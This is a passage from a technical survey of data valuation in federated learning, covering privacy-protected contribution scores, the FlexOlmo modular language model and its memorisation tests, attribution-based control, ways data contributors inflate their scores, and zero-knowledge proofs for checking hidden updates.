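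Their remedy is to reuse noisy gradients the contributor has already sent, which causes no further privacy loss. At the 50th evaluation, the average of all 50 gradients has one-fiftieth the noise variance of a single gradient. The average is slightly out of date because the model has changed, but in their tests it was closer to the true gradient than the newest noisy gradient was. They also discard the earliest evaluations, when there are few gradients to average.

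Zhou and colleagues tested this in federations of 50 contributors, some with wrong labels. With independent noise, the probability of ranking a bad contributor below a good one fell by 0.20 on handwritten digits and 0.17 on CIFAR-10, compared with scoring without DP. With reused gradients, it fell by 0.08 and 0.04. The model changes more between evaluations in federated learning than in ordinary valuation, so the team had to give the newest gradient extra weight and discard fewer early results.

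### Scoring hospitals instead of patients

Fu and colleagues' experiments score single records, and their most discouraging results do not necessarily apply to a few large organisations. When the players are hospitals, the smallest coalition is a whole hospital, so the scores never depend on unstable models trained on a handful of records.

Suppose A, B and C have 5,000 patients each, and changing one patient's record changes the accuracy of a model trained on $m$ records by at most $1/m$. Changing one record at B then moves the three Shapley values by at most 0.033 percentage points in total. The server could publish all three scores at $\varepsilon=1$ by adding noise of about 0.05 points to each, which hardly matters for scores of 4.17, 4.17 and 3.67.

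One small hospital can greatly increase the noise on every hospital's score. If B had only 100 patients, the noise would rise to about 1 point, mainly because one patient could change the accuracy of B's own model by a full point. Publishing scores after every round would also increase the noise. Over 100 rounds at the same total $\varepsilon$, it could reach nearly 5 points per round even with 5,000 patients at each hospital, so the server should publish only the final scores.

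The $1/m$ limit is an assumption, and nobody has proved a similar limit for the test accuracy of neural networks. A federation that wants a formal guarantee for a neural network can train it under DP and calculate scores only from the noisy updates. This protects patients in the training data with no additional privacy loss, but those in the test data still need separate protection. Each hospital could also score its own records using the sequence of models it receives during training, but the server's operator would then have to trust the scores the hospital reports.

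## Contributing a separately trained part of the model

Ordinary federated learning blends every contributor's updates into the same parameters, so a developer can't easily remove one contributor's part. A data owner can instead train a separate part of the model, called a module, and hand over only that. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) built a language model this way at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit. Each owner trains its module alone and on its own schedule, and the developer can add or remove modules without further training.

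### How the modules fit together

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from the surrounding text, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has several feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small component called the router chooses which of them process each token. Developers normally train the experts and the router together on all the data. FlexOlmo avoids this:

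1. The developer trains a model on public data and gives every owner a copy.
2. In each layer, the owner adds a second expert, which starts as an exact copy of the public one. The owner trains only the new experts and their routing vectors, which are lists of numbers that the router uses. The public experts and the attention blocks stay frozen.
3. The owner sends the new experts and routing vectors, which make up its module, to the developer.
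4. The developer places all the modules side by side in one model. The routing vectors, stacked into a table, form the router.

Owners never see each other's modules, but each module learns to work with the experts in the same frozen public model, so the modules also work reasonably well together. When Shi and colleagues trained the owners' experts without the frozen model, the average score in a test with four datasets fell from 46.7 to 38.8.

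An owner's routing vector starts as the average of numerical descriptions of its documents, so it reflects their subject matter. If $x$ is the list of numbers that represents a token, expert $i$ gets the score $r_i\cdot x$. The router turns the scores into weights $p_i$ and adds up the experts' outputs $M_i(x)$:

$$y=\sum_i p_i\,M_i(x),\qquad p_i=\frac{e^{r_i\cdot x}}{\sum_j e^{r_j\cdot x}}$$

Suppose the public expert scores 2 for a token, hospital A's expert scores 3 and hospital B's scores 1. Their weights are 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09. If A leaves the federation, the developer deletes A's module, and the weights become 0.73 for the public expert and 0.27 for B's. The full FlexOlmo model uses only the four highest-scoring experts for each token.

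During training, the router chooses only between an owner's expert and the public one, so the scores it gives the owner's expert may be too high in a model that also includes other owners' experts. Shi and colleagues correct for this by adding a negative constant to the score of each owner's expert. The developer can also tune the router after merging, using public documents that resemble each owner's private ones.

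Deleting a module removes its owner's data from the model because no other module learned from that data. A developer who has tuned the router should repeat the tuning, because the departed owner's choice of public documents also affected the other routing vectors. The owner must trust everyone who holds a copy of the module to delete it.

### Results with seven datasets

The public model had 7 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens. Shi and colleagues then trained seven modules, each on 50 billion tokens of one kind of text: news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics or Reddit posts. These datasets stood in for closed data, and no outside data owner took part. Some had once been freely available, and others represented subjects with little good public text.

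The next table shows some of the results on 31 tasks. Branch-Train-Merge, the strongest rival method, averages the predictions of separately trained models, giving more weight to models that predict the input text well.

| Task | Public model | Best expert alone | Branch-Train-Merge | FlexOlmo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 8.2 | 53.1 | 23.1 | 48.5 |
| Coding | 1.1 | 21.0 | 24.0 | 17.2 |
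| News writing | 76.0 | 77.7 | 73.6 | 80.7 |
| Poetry | 47.8 | 67.5 | 54.4 | 62.2 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 55.9 | 56.5 | 59.4 | 60.4 |
| Average of all categories | 42.4 | 41.8 | 47.6 | 52.4 |

FlexOlmo's average is 10 points, or 24%, higher than the public model's. The abstract reports an average improvement of 41%, which these averages don't support. About half of the gain came from mathematics and coding, which the public model could hardly do.

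To measure how much performance is lost by keeping the data apart, Shi and colleagues compared a smaller version of FlexOlmo, trained on public data and three other datasets, with a mixture-of-experts model trained on the combined data. FlexOlmo scored 47.8. The other model scored 46.3 with the same amount of computation, which was enough for only half the data, and 51.5 with twice the computation. A developer that could pool the data and double the computation would therefore gain 3.7 points.

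The owners also need considerable computing power. Training the public model took three days on 512 Nvidia H100 processors. At that rate, training on 50 billion tokens would take about ten days on eight of them, and probably longer because each token passes through two experts. Few hospitals have such machines or that much text.

### Recovering documents from a module

An owner who contributes a module keeps its documents but hands over weights that may have memorised some of them. Shi and colleagues tested for memorisation on 10,000 documents from the mathematics dataset. They gave the model 32 tokens from each and had it continue the text ten times. A document counted as recovered if any continuation was at least 90% similar to the original.

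| Model | Documents recovered |
|---|---|
| Public model, which had not seen the mathematics data | 0.1% |
| FlexOlmo with the mathematics module | 0.7% |
| Mathematics expert alone | 1.6% |
| Model trained 100 times over on a small dataset, to check that the attack works | 60% |

The public model "recovered" a few documents because their text was predictable. A developer who holds an expert module can query it alone, so its 1.6% recovery rate is probably a better guide to the risk than the full model's 0.7%. If the same rate held for a million patient letters, the developer could recover about 16,000 of them.

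Shi and colleagues consider these rates a likely upper limit because mathematics was their smallest dataset and the expert was trained on it three times. But they report 20.3 billion tokens of mathematics and only 9.9 billion of Reddit posts. Training on 50 billion tokens would have repeated the Reddit posts about five times, so the Reddit expert may have memorised more.

The attacker in this test already had part of each document. The test didn't cover membership inference, or attacks that compare a module's weights with the public weights it started from. For sensitive data, Shi and colleagues recommend training the module under differential privacy, which each owner can choose independently. They report no scores for modules trained this way.

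### Later versions and actual use

One project outside Ai2, Danish Foundation Models, has adopted the design. It develops open models for the Danish language and, according to Ai2's *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026), wants to combine modules from institutions that can't share their data, such as hospitals and public bodies. Ai2 doesn't name any institution that has trained a module on its own closed data.

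The Danish researchers first had to make the modules smaller. A FlexOlmo model grows by billions of parameters with each owner, which soon makes it too large for the machines that the project's partners have. Pirchert, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *FlexMoRE*, store only an approximation of how each expert differs from the public one. If $W_0$ is a matrix of public weights and $W_i$ is the expert's version, then

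$$W_i \approx W_0 + B_iA_i$$

where $B_i$ has only $r$ columns and $A_i$ only $r$ rows. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers and $r=64$, the two thin matrices hold about 524,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

Pirchert and colleagues compressed six of the experts Ai2 had published. The combined model shrank from 33.27 to 10.75 billion parameters, while its average score rose from 45.46 to 47.18. They chose the size of each compressed expert using some of the benchmarks in this average, so part of the improvement may come from that choice.

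*Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven et al., 2026) extends modular training to the later stages in which a model learns to follow instructions, use tools and refuse unsafe requests. Freezing everything except the experts worked badly at these stages, so the method also trains the shared layers and averages them across the experts. A model with modules for mathematics, code, tool use and safety scored 49.1, compared with 50.5 for a model retrained on everything.

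This method gives owners less separation than FlexOlmo does. The averaged layers can retain information from each owner's data, so deleting an expert does not remove all of its owner's influence. Whoever trains the router also needs examples from every dataset.

*EMO* (2026) moves further away from having one module per owner. According to Ai2, its experts develop their own specialities during training, so a developer doesn't have to define them in advance. But an expert that specialises in medicine, say, could have learned from several hospitals, and deleting it would not remove any one hospital's data.

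### Scoring owners by removing their modules

FlexOlmo's design would also make contribution scores much easier to compute. This is an inference, since Shi and colleagues do not compute such scores. Seven modules form 128 combinations, including the public model with no modules added. The developer could test every combination by switching modules off, without retraining anything, then use the results to calculate exact Shapley values or leave-one-out scores.

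The scores would also avoid a problem with the round-by-round method, where every coalition starts from a model that the other contributors may already have influenced. Each FlexOlmo module learns only from its owner's data and the public model, so combining the modules of hospitals A and C gives the model they would have produced if B had never joined. The match is exact only if the developer doesn't tune the router or tunes it separately for every combination. Skipping the tuning lowers FlexOlmo's average only from 52.4 to 51.3.

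Shi and colleagues tested removing one module, the news module. Without it, the model wrote worse news articles but did about as well as before on other tasks.

Testing each expert on its own would be misleading. All seven had lower averages than the public model because they did badly outside their own subjects, so each dataset would appear to do harm. Testing each one beside the public model is fairer but ignores overlap between owners, which Morrison and colleagues' results show can be large. The table gives each expert's gain in overall score, in points, when it was the only addition to the original model and when it joined the experts listed above it.

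| Expert | Gain as the only addition | Gain when added in this order |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 8.0 | 7.6 |
| Code | 7.5 | 3.4 |
| Tool use | 5.9 | 4.2 |
| Safety | 4.3 | 2.6 |
| Total | 25.7 | 17.8 |

The code expert was worth less than half as much after the mathematics expert had joined. Part of the overlap was in safety. The experts for mathematics, code and tool use each raised the safety score from 51.3 to at least 75, probably because every expert's training included the same general instruction data. A Shapley value would average over all 24 orders of joining, but it would still credit the owners for general data they had not supplied.

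A more basic limit is that removing a module measures the module's value, which depends on how well its owner trained it as well as on the data. Compression alone improved some of Pirchert and colleagues' experts by up to 7%, with no change to the data. A module's value also depends on how its owner prepares the data. Before training the Reddit module, Shi and colleagues had a language model rewrite the posts as exam questions. In a separate test, this raised the general-knowledge score from 62% to 66%.

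A hospital with excellent records but little experience training models could therefore score below a hospital with worse records and better engineers. The developer could give every owner the same training instructions, but it couldn't see whether the owners followed them. It also couldn't tell from a low score whether the data were poor, the training went wrong or the owner had tampered with the module.

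The developer's choices also affect the scores. Tuning the router lowered FlexOlmo's mathematics score from 52.1 to 48.5 and raised its general question-answering score from 53.2 to 59.8. The owner of the mathematics data would probably prefer the untuned version.

### Attribution-based control

FlexOlmo lets a developer choose which modules to use. Trask and Strahm (2025), in *Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI*, want owners and users to make that choice for each prediction. Both work at OpenMined, a non-profit organisation that develops privacy software. Their proposal, attribution-based control, has two criteria:

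- Data owners can control which predictions their data support.
- Users can control which data sources contribute to the predictions they receive.

An owner could then charge each time its data were useful, much as musicians earn royalties when somebody plays their songs. Trask and Strahm want the US government to fund the development of such systems, as it funded ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet.

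OpenMined's position paper *AI's data scarcity problem can be solved through existing techniques* explains the difficulty with simple arithmetic. Someone who sees only the number 7 can't tell whether it came from 1 + 6 or 2 + 5, and training likewise adds many sources together in the same weights. Keeping the sources side by side, as FlexOlmo does with its modules, preserves their identity. But the position paper acknowledges three assumptions that still need testing:

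- Networks can separate common knowledge, such as grammar, from knowledge that belongs to one source.
- The source-specific part can be divided among the sources.
- Parts from different sources can be combined efficiently.

FlexOlmo's results offer some support for the last two, but only with seven sources.

FlexOlmo doesn't satisfy the first criterion, because whoever holds a module decides when to use it. To keep control, owners could run their modules on their own machines, but the model would have to contact those machines in each of its 32 layers for every token. If each exchange took 20 milliseconds, a 500-token answer would take more than five minutes.

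Trask and Strahm suggest secure hardware and encrypted computation, and describe the overhead as comparable to that of HTTPS, the encryption that websites use. Secure hardware may come close to this, but multi-party computation does not, since SecDVA needed more than two hours to value 32 records. In its 2026 article *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs*, OpenMined says that it is now testing attribution-based control, and acknowledges that tracing sources and changing permissions become much harder once developers have merged the weights of several models.

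The case for the proposal rests partly on how much data it could make available. Trask and Strahm put the world's digitised data at 180 to 200 zettabytes, where a zettabyte is a billion terabytes. The largest training set they found was about 180 terabytes. These figures imply a ratio of about a billion, more than the million in their title. However, the ratio overstates the supply of useful data in two ways.

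The first problem is that the total appears to be the amount of data created in a year rather than the amount stored. The market research company IDC measures how much data the world creates or copies each year. Its *Data Creation and Replication Will Grow at a Faster Rate* gives 64.2 zettabytes for 2020 and forecasts growth of 23% a year, which comes to 181 zettabytes for 2025. Less than 2% of the new data from 2020 was still stored the following year.

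Language models also learn mainly from text, which makes up a tiny part of this total. Educating Silicon's *How much LLM training data is there in the limit* (2024) estimates that all the world's text might come to 2,000 trillion tokens, about 130 times the training set of Meta's Llama 3. Stored emails and instant messages account for 1,850 trillion of these. OpenMined's position paper cites the same estimate but incorrectly gives the 1,850 trillion as the amount people write every day.

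A 130-fold increase would still be large, but most of it would have to come from private correspondence. In *Will we run out of data*, Epoch AI considers such data unlikely to be used at scale, because they raise legal problems and are scattered across several platforms. Trask and Strahm expect owners to contribute more once they can control and charge for each use. Medical, financial and industrial records could also be valuable for specialised models even if they add few tokens, but the number of zettabytes is a poor measure of how much any of them would improve a model.

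## How contributors can inflate their scores, and scoring rules that resist it

Contributors who are paid by score have a motive to cheat. Researchers have proposed scoring rules that make particular kinds of cheating unprofitable, but most either assume that contributors don't collude or require the server to see data that a federation is meant to hide.

### Cheating only in the scoring runs

In 2025, Zheng and colleagues described the data overvaluation attack. It works when the server scores data by having contributors train extra models on different parts of their data. The attacker uses its real data in the main training run, so the final model doesn't get worse, but uses other data in the extra runs. The server receives only the resulting models.

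Suppose contributor 1 holds two blocks of records, a and b, and contributor 2 holds one block, c. Any one block raises the model's accuracy by 8 points, any two by 11 and all three by 12. The server calculates a Shapley value for each block and adds up the values of each contributor's blocks. Every block gets 4 points, so contributor 1 gets 8 and contributor 2 gets 4. Contributor 1's total is a weighted sum of the seven gains:

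| Blocks used | a | b | c | a and b | a and c | b and c | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | 8 | 8 | 8 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 12 |
| Weight in contributor 1's score | 1/6 | 1/6 | -1/3 | 1/3 | -1/6 | -1/6 | 2/3 |

The weight for a and c is negative because of b. A better model from a and c increases the value a adds by joining c, which has a weight of 1/6, but reduces the value b adds by joining them both, which has a larger weight of 1/3.

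Contributor 1 therefore wants the models trained on a and c, and on b and c, to perform badly, and it can scramble its labels in those two runs. If this lowers each model's gain from 11 points to 5, contributor 1's score rises by one point per run, from 8 to 10, and contributor 2's falls from 4 to 2. Contributor 1 can also secretly train on both a and b whenever the server asks for a model trained on only one of them. This raises each of those gains from 8 to 11 and brings contributor 1's score to 11 of the 12 points.

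Zheng and colleagues tested the attack with three contributors, one of whom cheated. The table shows how much the attacker's score rose.

| Type of federation | Data | Shapley value | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | Apartment rents | 139% | 53,265% |
| Vertical | Bank marketing | 106% | 5,539% |
| Hybrid (different people and different columns) | Diabetes | 210% | 9,738% |

The leave-one-out percentages are so large partly because the honest scores were close to zero. On the rental data, the score rose from about 0.004 to about 2. The attack also misled the server about which data to use next. After the attack, a model trained on the two rental blocks with the highest Shapley values reached 83.5% accuracy, compared with 89.9% when everyone was honest.

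### Truth-Shapley

To find scores that resist the attack, Zheng and colleagues start from the general form of the weighted sum in the example:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \beta_i(S)\, v(S)$$

If a run uses only part of contributor $i$'s data, the weight $\beta_i(S)$ must be zero, or $i$ could gain by making that model better or worse. The run must also have no effect on the other contributors' combined score. If the run uses all of $i$'s data, the weight must not be negative, so that $i$ can gain only by making the model as good as possible. In this case, the run must also not raise the other contributors' combined score.

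Zheng and colleagues prove that honesty gives every contributor its best expected score exactly when the weights meet these conditions, provided that contributors hold a certain belief about their own data. If the scores must also add up to the total gain, only models trained on whole datasets can affect a contributor's total. Truth-Shapley therefore applies the ordinary Shapley formula to contributors instead of blocks:

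$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\cdot 11 + \tfrac12(12-8) = 7.5, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12\cdot 8 + \tfrac12(12-11) = 4.5$$

The models for a and c and for b and c no longer affect contributor 1's total of 7.5 points. The server still uses them in a second Shapley calculation, which divides those points between contributor 1's blocks, so lying about these models can only move credit from one of its own blocks to the other. The Shapley values for hospitals A, B and C already treated each hospital's data as a whole. The attack matters when a server values parts of datasets separately and adds up the results.

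Truth-Shapley keeps linearity and efficiency but gives up full symmetry. It gives equal scores to equally useful contributors, and to equally useful blocks within one contributor's dataset, but it can give different scores to equally useful blocks from different contributors. In the example, c gets 4.5 points while a and b, which are just as useful, get 3.75 each. Truth-Shapley similarly restricts the dummy axiom, which says that a block's score equals its gain if that gain never depends on the other blocks. Zheng and colleagues prove that no other score satisfies linearity, efficiency and these restricted axioms. In their tests, the attack had no effect on Truth-Shapley, and the two highest-scoring rental blocks gave 90.6% accuracy.

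The proof requires each contributor to believe that no data it could submit would produce a better model than its real dataset, whatever the others submit. Zheng and colleagues argue that a contributor who knew of better data would have used them in the main run, but this isn't always true. Suppose contributor 1 finds public data similar to c. These add nothing to the main run, where c is already included, but they help in the run without contributor 2. By adding them there, contributor 1 could raise the gain from 11 to 12 and its score from 7.5 to 8. A contributor who knows the test set could likewise choose records to suit it.

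Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the belief also fails for a contributor who wants to damage the shared model. The belief is most plausible in a federation whose members all need the model and have already contributed all their useful data. Committing to a dataset would prevent members from switching data only if they also had to prove that every run used that dataset.

### Splitting a dataset between accounts

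Truth-Shapley gives contributors a reason to split their data. If contributor 1 registers a and b under separate names, the server scores three equal contributors at 4 points each, so contributor 1 gets 8 points in total instead of 7.5. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, call this a shell company attack. They prove that it raises the attacker's total score on average if the gains from more data shrink quickly at first and then more slowly, as they do here (8, 3 and 1).

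Their remedy is to give each contributor the sum of the Shapley values of its individual records, which stays the same however the contributor divides them. But this sum depends on models trained on parts of a dataset, and the overvaluation attack exploits those models. Lee and colleagues prove that no other score satisfies their axioms, and Zheng and colleagues prove that no score that uses such models can resist overvaluation. So when contributors train the models, no score can both satisfy the axioms and resist overvaluation. A server could avoid this conflict by training the models itself, but it would need access to the contributors' data.

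Splitting increases an owner's share even more when datasets are useful only together. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) gives an example in which two datasets are worth 0 alone and 1 together, so each owner gets 1/2. If one owner splits its dataset between two accounts, and the model needs both parts as well as the other owner's dataset, each account gets 1/3 and the owner who split collects 2/3. With $k$ accounts, that owner would collect $k/(k+1)$. Burnat and Davidson conclude that no rule can give every account its exact Shapley value and also prevent owners from gaining by using false names.

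An owner can also put copies of its records in several accounts. In Burnat and Davidson's defence, the server groups records that look nearly identical and keeps one representative of each group. It then calculates a Shapley value for each group and divides it among the accounts that supplied the group's records. They tested this on synthetic data with eight owners, each holding 60 records. The table shows the cheating owner's payment as a multiple of its honest payment.

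| Trick | Ordinary Shapley value | Similar records grouped | True owners known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting the data between three accounts | 1.60 | 1.61 | 1.00 |
| Splitting and adding exact copies | 1.74 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Splitting and adding slightly altered copies | 1.74 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Grouping removed the profit from copying but not from splitting, because the parts of a split dataset have no records in common. To prevent splitting, the server's operator has to know who owns each account. Ownership is easier to verify in a federation of hospitals, which can show registration documents, than in an open marketplace or among companies with many subsidiaries.

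Grouping can also backfire if it merges records that only look alike. When such mistakes were common and each group's value was divided equally among its accounts, the cheating owner's multiple rose to 2.46. The right similarity threshold depends on the data. A cosine similarity of 0.95 worked for photographs, but it missed altered copies of news articles, and the multiple was 1.78.

The server in a federation can't see the records. Hospitals could exchange encrypted fingerprints of their records to find exact copies, but this would miss a slightly altered copy because its fingerprint would be completely different.

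### Manipulating the updates

Overvaluation is impossible when the server calculates scores from updates it has already received, because there are no extra runs. A contributor can still design its update to score well. *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (Pejo, Biczok and colleagues, 2025) tested two such attacks in federations of five contributors, assuming that the attacker sees everyone else's updates before sending its own.

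In the first attack, Self Improvement, the attacker also has the server's whole test set and adjusts its update to maximise its own score. On census records divided evenly among the contributors, attacking in several rounds raised the attacker's GTG-Shapley score by an average of 236% and its leave-one-out score by 2,120%, again from very low starting points. Pejo and colleagues suggest the attacker deserves the higher score, since its update improves the model by the agreed measure. That is doubtful, because the attacker has in effect trained on the test records, and better results on them may not carry over to new cases.

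In the second attack, Targeted Decrease, the attacker tries to lower a rival's score. The attack needed only 1% to 3% of the test set, but the attacker's own score always fell by more than the rival's. Repeating the attack also damaged the model enough for ordinary monitoring to reveal it. Secure aggregation would make both attacks harder by hiding the other updates from the attacker, but it would also make these scores impossible to compute.

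Even without manipulation, scores depend on the aggregation rule, as Geimer and colleagues showed. Pejo and colleagues tested whether scores still follow data quality under five aggregation rules. They gave five contributors CIFAR-10 photographs with labels that ranged from all correct to all random, and scored them by a version of cosine similarity. With ordinary averaging, the contributor with correct labels got 21.5% of the total score and the one with random labels got 17.3%. With Krum, a rule that discards outliers, the contributor with random labels scored higher, at 21.2% compared with 18.8%. GTG-Shapley scores didn't follow label quality under any of the five rules.

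Some reported distortions are smaller. For contributors with very different data, Pejo and colleagues describe a sizable change in the cosine scores under two rules designed for such data, but each contributor's average share changed by at most 0.1 percentage points.

### Paying for agreement

A free-rider tries to collect a reward without gathering data or training on it. Pejo and colleagues describe an earlier attack, ACE, in which a contributor predicts the next combined model and sends an update that resembles it, earning a high cosine score without good training data. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* warns that any reward for resembling the combined model invites such manipulation.

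A buyer without a test set can judge a contributor only by comparing its data with other contributors' data. *Incentivizing Truthful Data Contributions in a Marketplace for Mean Estimation* (2025) shows that when there are no other contributors, a seller earns most by inventing its numbers and saving the cost of collecting real ones, if its expected payment is the same whichever distribution the numbers come from.

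Peer prediction pays contributors for agreeing with one another more often than chance would explain. *Securely Trading Unverifiable Information without Trust* (2019) applies it to hospitals that label medical images when nobody knows the true diagnosis. Suppose two hospitals label the same scans. Each marks half of them as ill, and they agree on 80%. Random labels in the same proportions would agree on 50%, so each hospital is paid for the 30-point difference. A free-rider that labels scans at random, or marks them all healthy, agrees with the other hospital no more often than chance and earns nothing.

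Correlated agreement, a version that *Incentives for Federated Learning* (2020) applies to model training, measures this for each pair of labels $k$ and $l$:

$$\Delta(k,l)=\Pr(y_i=k,\,y_j=l)-\Pr(y_i=k)\Pr(y_j=l)$$

Here $y_i$ and $y_j$ are the two hospitals' labels for the same scan. Both hospitals mark the same 40% of scans as ill, so $\Delta(\text{ill},\text{ill})$ is 0.40 - 0.25 = 0.15. The value for two healthy labels is also 0.15, and the two values add up to the 30 points. Lv and colleagues base their test-free scores on the same idea.

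Chen, Shen and Zheng (2020), in *Truthful Data Acquisition via Peer Prediction*, extend the method to whole datasets. Let $\theta$ be the unknown fact that the data are meant to reveal, $D_i$ contributor $i$'s dataset and $D_{-i}$ everyone else's. The payment is based on

$$\log \sum_\theta \frac{p(\theta\mid D_i)\,p(\theta\mid D_{-i})}{p(\theta)}$$

This score is high when both datasets point to the same answer and that answer was not obvious beforehand. Suppose the question is whether a drug works, and the probability that it does is 50% before anyone looks at the data. One hospital's records raise the probability to 80%. The other hospitals' records, on their own, will put it at either 90% or 10%, and will point to the right answer nine times out of ten. If the first hospital reports honestly, its average score is 0.12.

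If the hospital submits every record twice, its evidence looks stronger than it is, and the probability rises to 94%. The hospital then earns more when the others agree and loses more when they don't, but its average falls to 0.08. The formula therefore discourages duplication without anyone having to find the copies.

### Collusion and honest minorities

The guarantee by Chen and colleagues holds only if everyone else is honest. The two hospitals labelling scans could secretly agree to mark scans with even file numbers as ill and the rest as healthy. Without looking at the images, they would agree on every scan, which is 50 points more often than chance, and earn more than the 30 points they got for honest work. Such a deal is easier to arrange in a federation of a few organisations that know one another.

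Peer prediction can also penalise honest contributors whose data are unusual. According to *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* (2025), earlier methods that compare each submission with everyone else's make honesty an equilibrium when all the data come from the same distribution. Suppose one hospital treats patients with a gene variant that stops the drug from working. It honestly reports a probability of 20% while the others report 90%. The formula gives it -0.65, the same score as a hospital that invented data pointing to 20%.

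The hospital would do better to leave those patients out, although their records may be the ones the developer most needs. Chen and colleagues advise the buyer to include every relevant factor in $\theta$. That would solve the problem here, but only if the buyer already knew about the gene variant. Scores based on the similarity of updates also give contributors a reason to withhold rare cases. Sim, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* that a contributor can raise such a score by sending only data from the most common class.

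They also show that peer prediction pays two contributors the same amount even when one has much better data, because the formula doesn't change if $D_i$ and $D_{-i}$ swap places.

### Keeping the test set secret

Sim and colleagues try to combine honesty and fairness by using test records $T$ that no contributor has seen. They define the value of a coalition's data $D_C$ as the amount by which the data raise the log-probability of those records under an agreed statistical model:

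$$v(D_C)=\log p(T\mid D_C)-\log p(T)$$

They then calculate Shapley values from these utilities and prove that a contributor maximises its expected score by submitting its true dataset if the others are honest and the test records fit the agreed model. Two contributors with 400 and 300 records, who would receive equal payments under peer prediction, get scores of 0.098 and 0.066. A hospital with unusual patients can also score well under this rule if the test set includes such patients.

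In Sim and colleagues' experiments with three contributors, one contributor tried submitting half its data, three copies of its data, wrong labels, invented records or noisy measurements. Each of these earned less than submitting its data honestly. But when the researchers added enough noise to the test labels, submitting less data or noisier data could earn more. A cap on payments also weakens the incentive to be honest, because a contributor whose honest score is above the cap may also be able to reach the cap with duplicated data.

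If there is no test set, Sim and colleagues set aside part of every contributor's data and test each contributor on what was set aside from the others. Contributors can't raise their own scores by choosing what to set aside, but they can affect everyone else's. When one contributor invented records, the two honest contributors' rewards also fell, because some of the invented records were in the data used to test those two.

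The method requires a trusted mediator who receives all the datasets, and Sim and colleagues leave federated learning to future work. A secret test set also rules out Everybody-Else and other scores that contributors calculate themselves from a shared test set.

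## Checking the quality of contributions that cannot be inspected

A federation can try to detect bad contributions instead of making them unprofitable. Some result from poisoning, in which a contributor alters its data or update to damage the model. Others are honest mistakes, such as mislabelled scans. Under secure aggregation the server sees neither the data nor the update, so the contributor has to supply evidence. The table lists what such evidence can establish, from easiest to hardest.

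| What the server wants to know | Evidence | What the server still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The update has an allowed size and form | Zero-knowledge proof about the masked update | How the contributor produced the update |
| The update came from the agreed training procedure | Proof of training, or a signed report from trusted hardware | Which data went in |
| The training used one fixed dataset | Commitment to the dataset before training | Whether the records are true |
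| The records are true and useful | Signatures from the devices that made the records, tests on other data | The labels, the choice of records and the test data |

Cryptography can establish everything in the table except whether the records are true and useful. A proof relates numbers to other numbers, so it can't show whether a patient had the disease.

### Proving something about a hidden number

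A zero-knowledge proof convinces the server that a statement about a secret number is true and reveals nothing else about the number. The contributor first commits to the number. Let $G$ and $H$ be two public points on an elliptic curve, where multiplying a point by a number is quick but nobody knows a practical way to work backwards to the number. To commit to 6, a hospital draws a random number, say 50, and publishes

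$$C = 6G + 50H$$

The random part prevents anyone from finding the 6 by trying small numbers, and the hospital can't later pretend that $C$ contains a different number. To show that it knows what $C$ contains, the hospital answers a challenge:

1. It draws two more random numbers, 31 and 12, and sends $31G + 12H$.
2. The server replies with a random number, 7.
3. The hospital sends 31 + 7 × 6 = 73 and 12 + 7 × 50 = 362.
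4. The server checks that $73G + 362H$ equals $(31G + 12H) + 7C$.

The server can't recover the 6 from the 73 because it doesn't have the 31. A hospital that didn't know the contents of $C$ could prepare for only one challenge, and real protocols have far too many possible challenges for it to guess the right one. In practice, the hospital derives the challenge from a hash of its own message, so it can send the whole proof in one message.

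To prove that the number is small, the hospital writes 6 in binary as 110, commits to each digit and proves that each is 0 or 1. The server multiplies the three commitments by 4, 2 and 1 and checks that they add up to $C$. The hospital chooses the random parts so that they add up too. Three binary digits can only form a number from 0 to 7. Similar proofs can limit every parameter in an update, or the update's overall length.

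### Checking the size of masked updates

In 2017, Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh introduced Prio, an early system for checking contributions without seeing them. Contributors split each number into shares and send one share to each of several servers, which check the number jointly. The servers must not collude, which is hard to guarantee when one developer runs them all.

*RoFL* (2021) needs only one server, because each contributor attaches commitments to its masked update and a proof that the update is within a size limit. But according to *EIFFeL* (2021), RoFL can only detect an invalid update, not remove it, since the masks cancel only when every update is in the sum. A single contributor could stop every round by sending an invalid update each time. EIFFeL removes invalid updates and can also check conditions other than size. Each contributor splits its update among all the others, who check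 it, so the work per contributor grows with the square of their number and is about 10,000 times greater with 1,000 phones than with ten hospitals.

ACORN (2023) made the proofs smaller, and one version also removes cheaters. With 1,000 contributors, that version typically needs 9 to 13 rounds of messages for each sum. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2025) needs three. In the paper's simulations with 1,000 contributors, one sum took 37 to 55 seconds, compared with at least 203 to 341 seconds for ACORN. Most of the difference was time spent waiting for slow devices.

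For an update with about 1,000 parameters, an Armadillo contributor computes for 1.1 seconds and sends 166 kilobytes. For 16,000 parameters, these figures rise to 15 seconds and 660 kilobytes. If the time kept growing in proportion, a contributor would compute for more than two and a half hours per round for a network with 10 million parameters. Ma and colleagues designed the system for small models and exclude large language models. Armadillo protects the updates only from a server that follows the protocol.

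Other systems use different cryptography. *Secure and Verifiable Data Collaboration with Low-Cost Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2023) uses a probabilistic check to reduce the work, and *Zero-Knowledge Federated Learning with Lattice-Based Hybrid Encryption for Quantum-Resilient Medical AI* (2026) replaces elliptic curves with a method meant to withstand quantum computers.

### What a size limit prevents

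If ten contributors have equal weight and no update may be longer than 1, one contributor can move the average by at most 0.1 per round. Without the limit, it could send an update of length 10 and move the average by 1.

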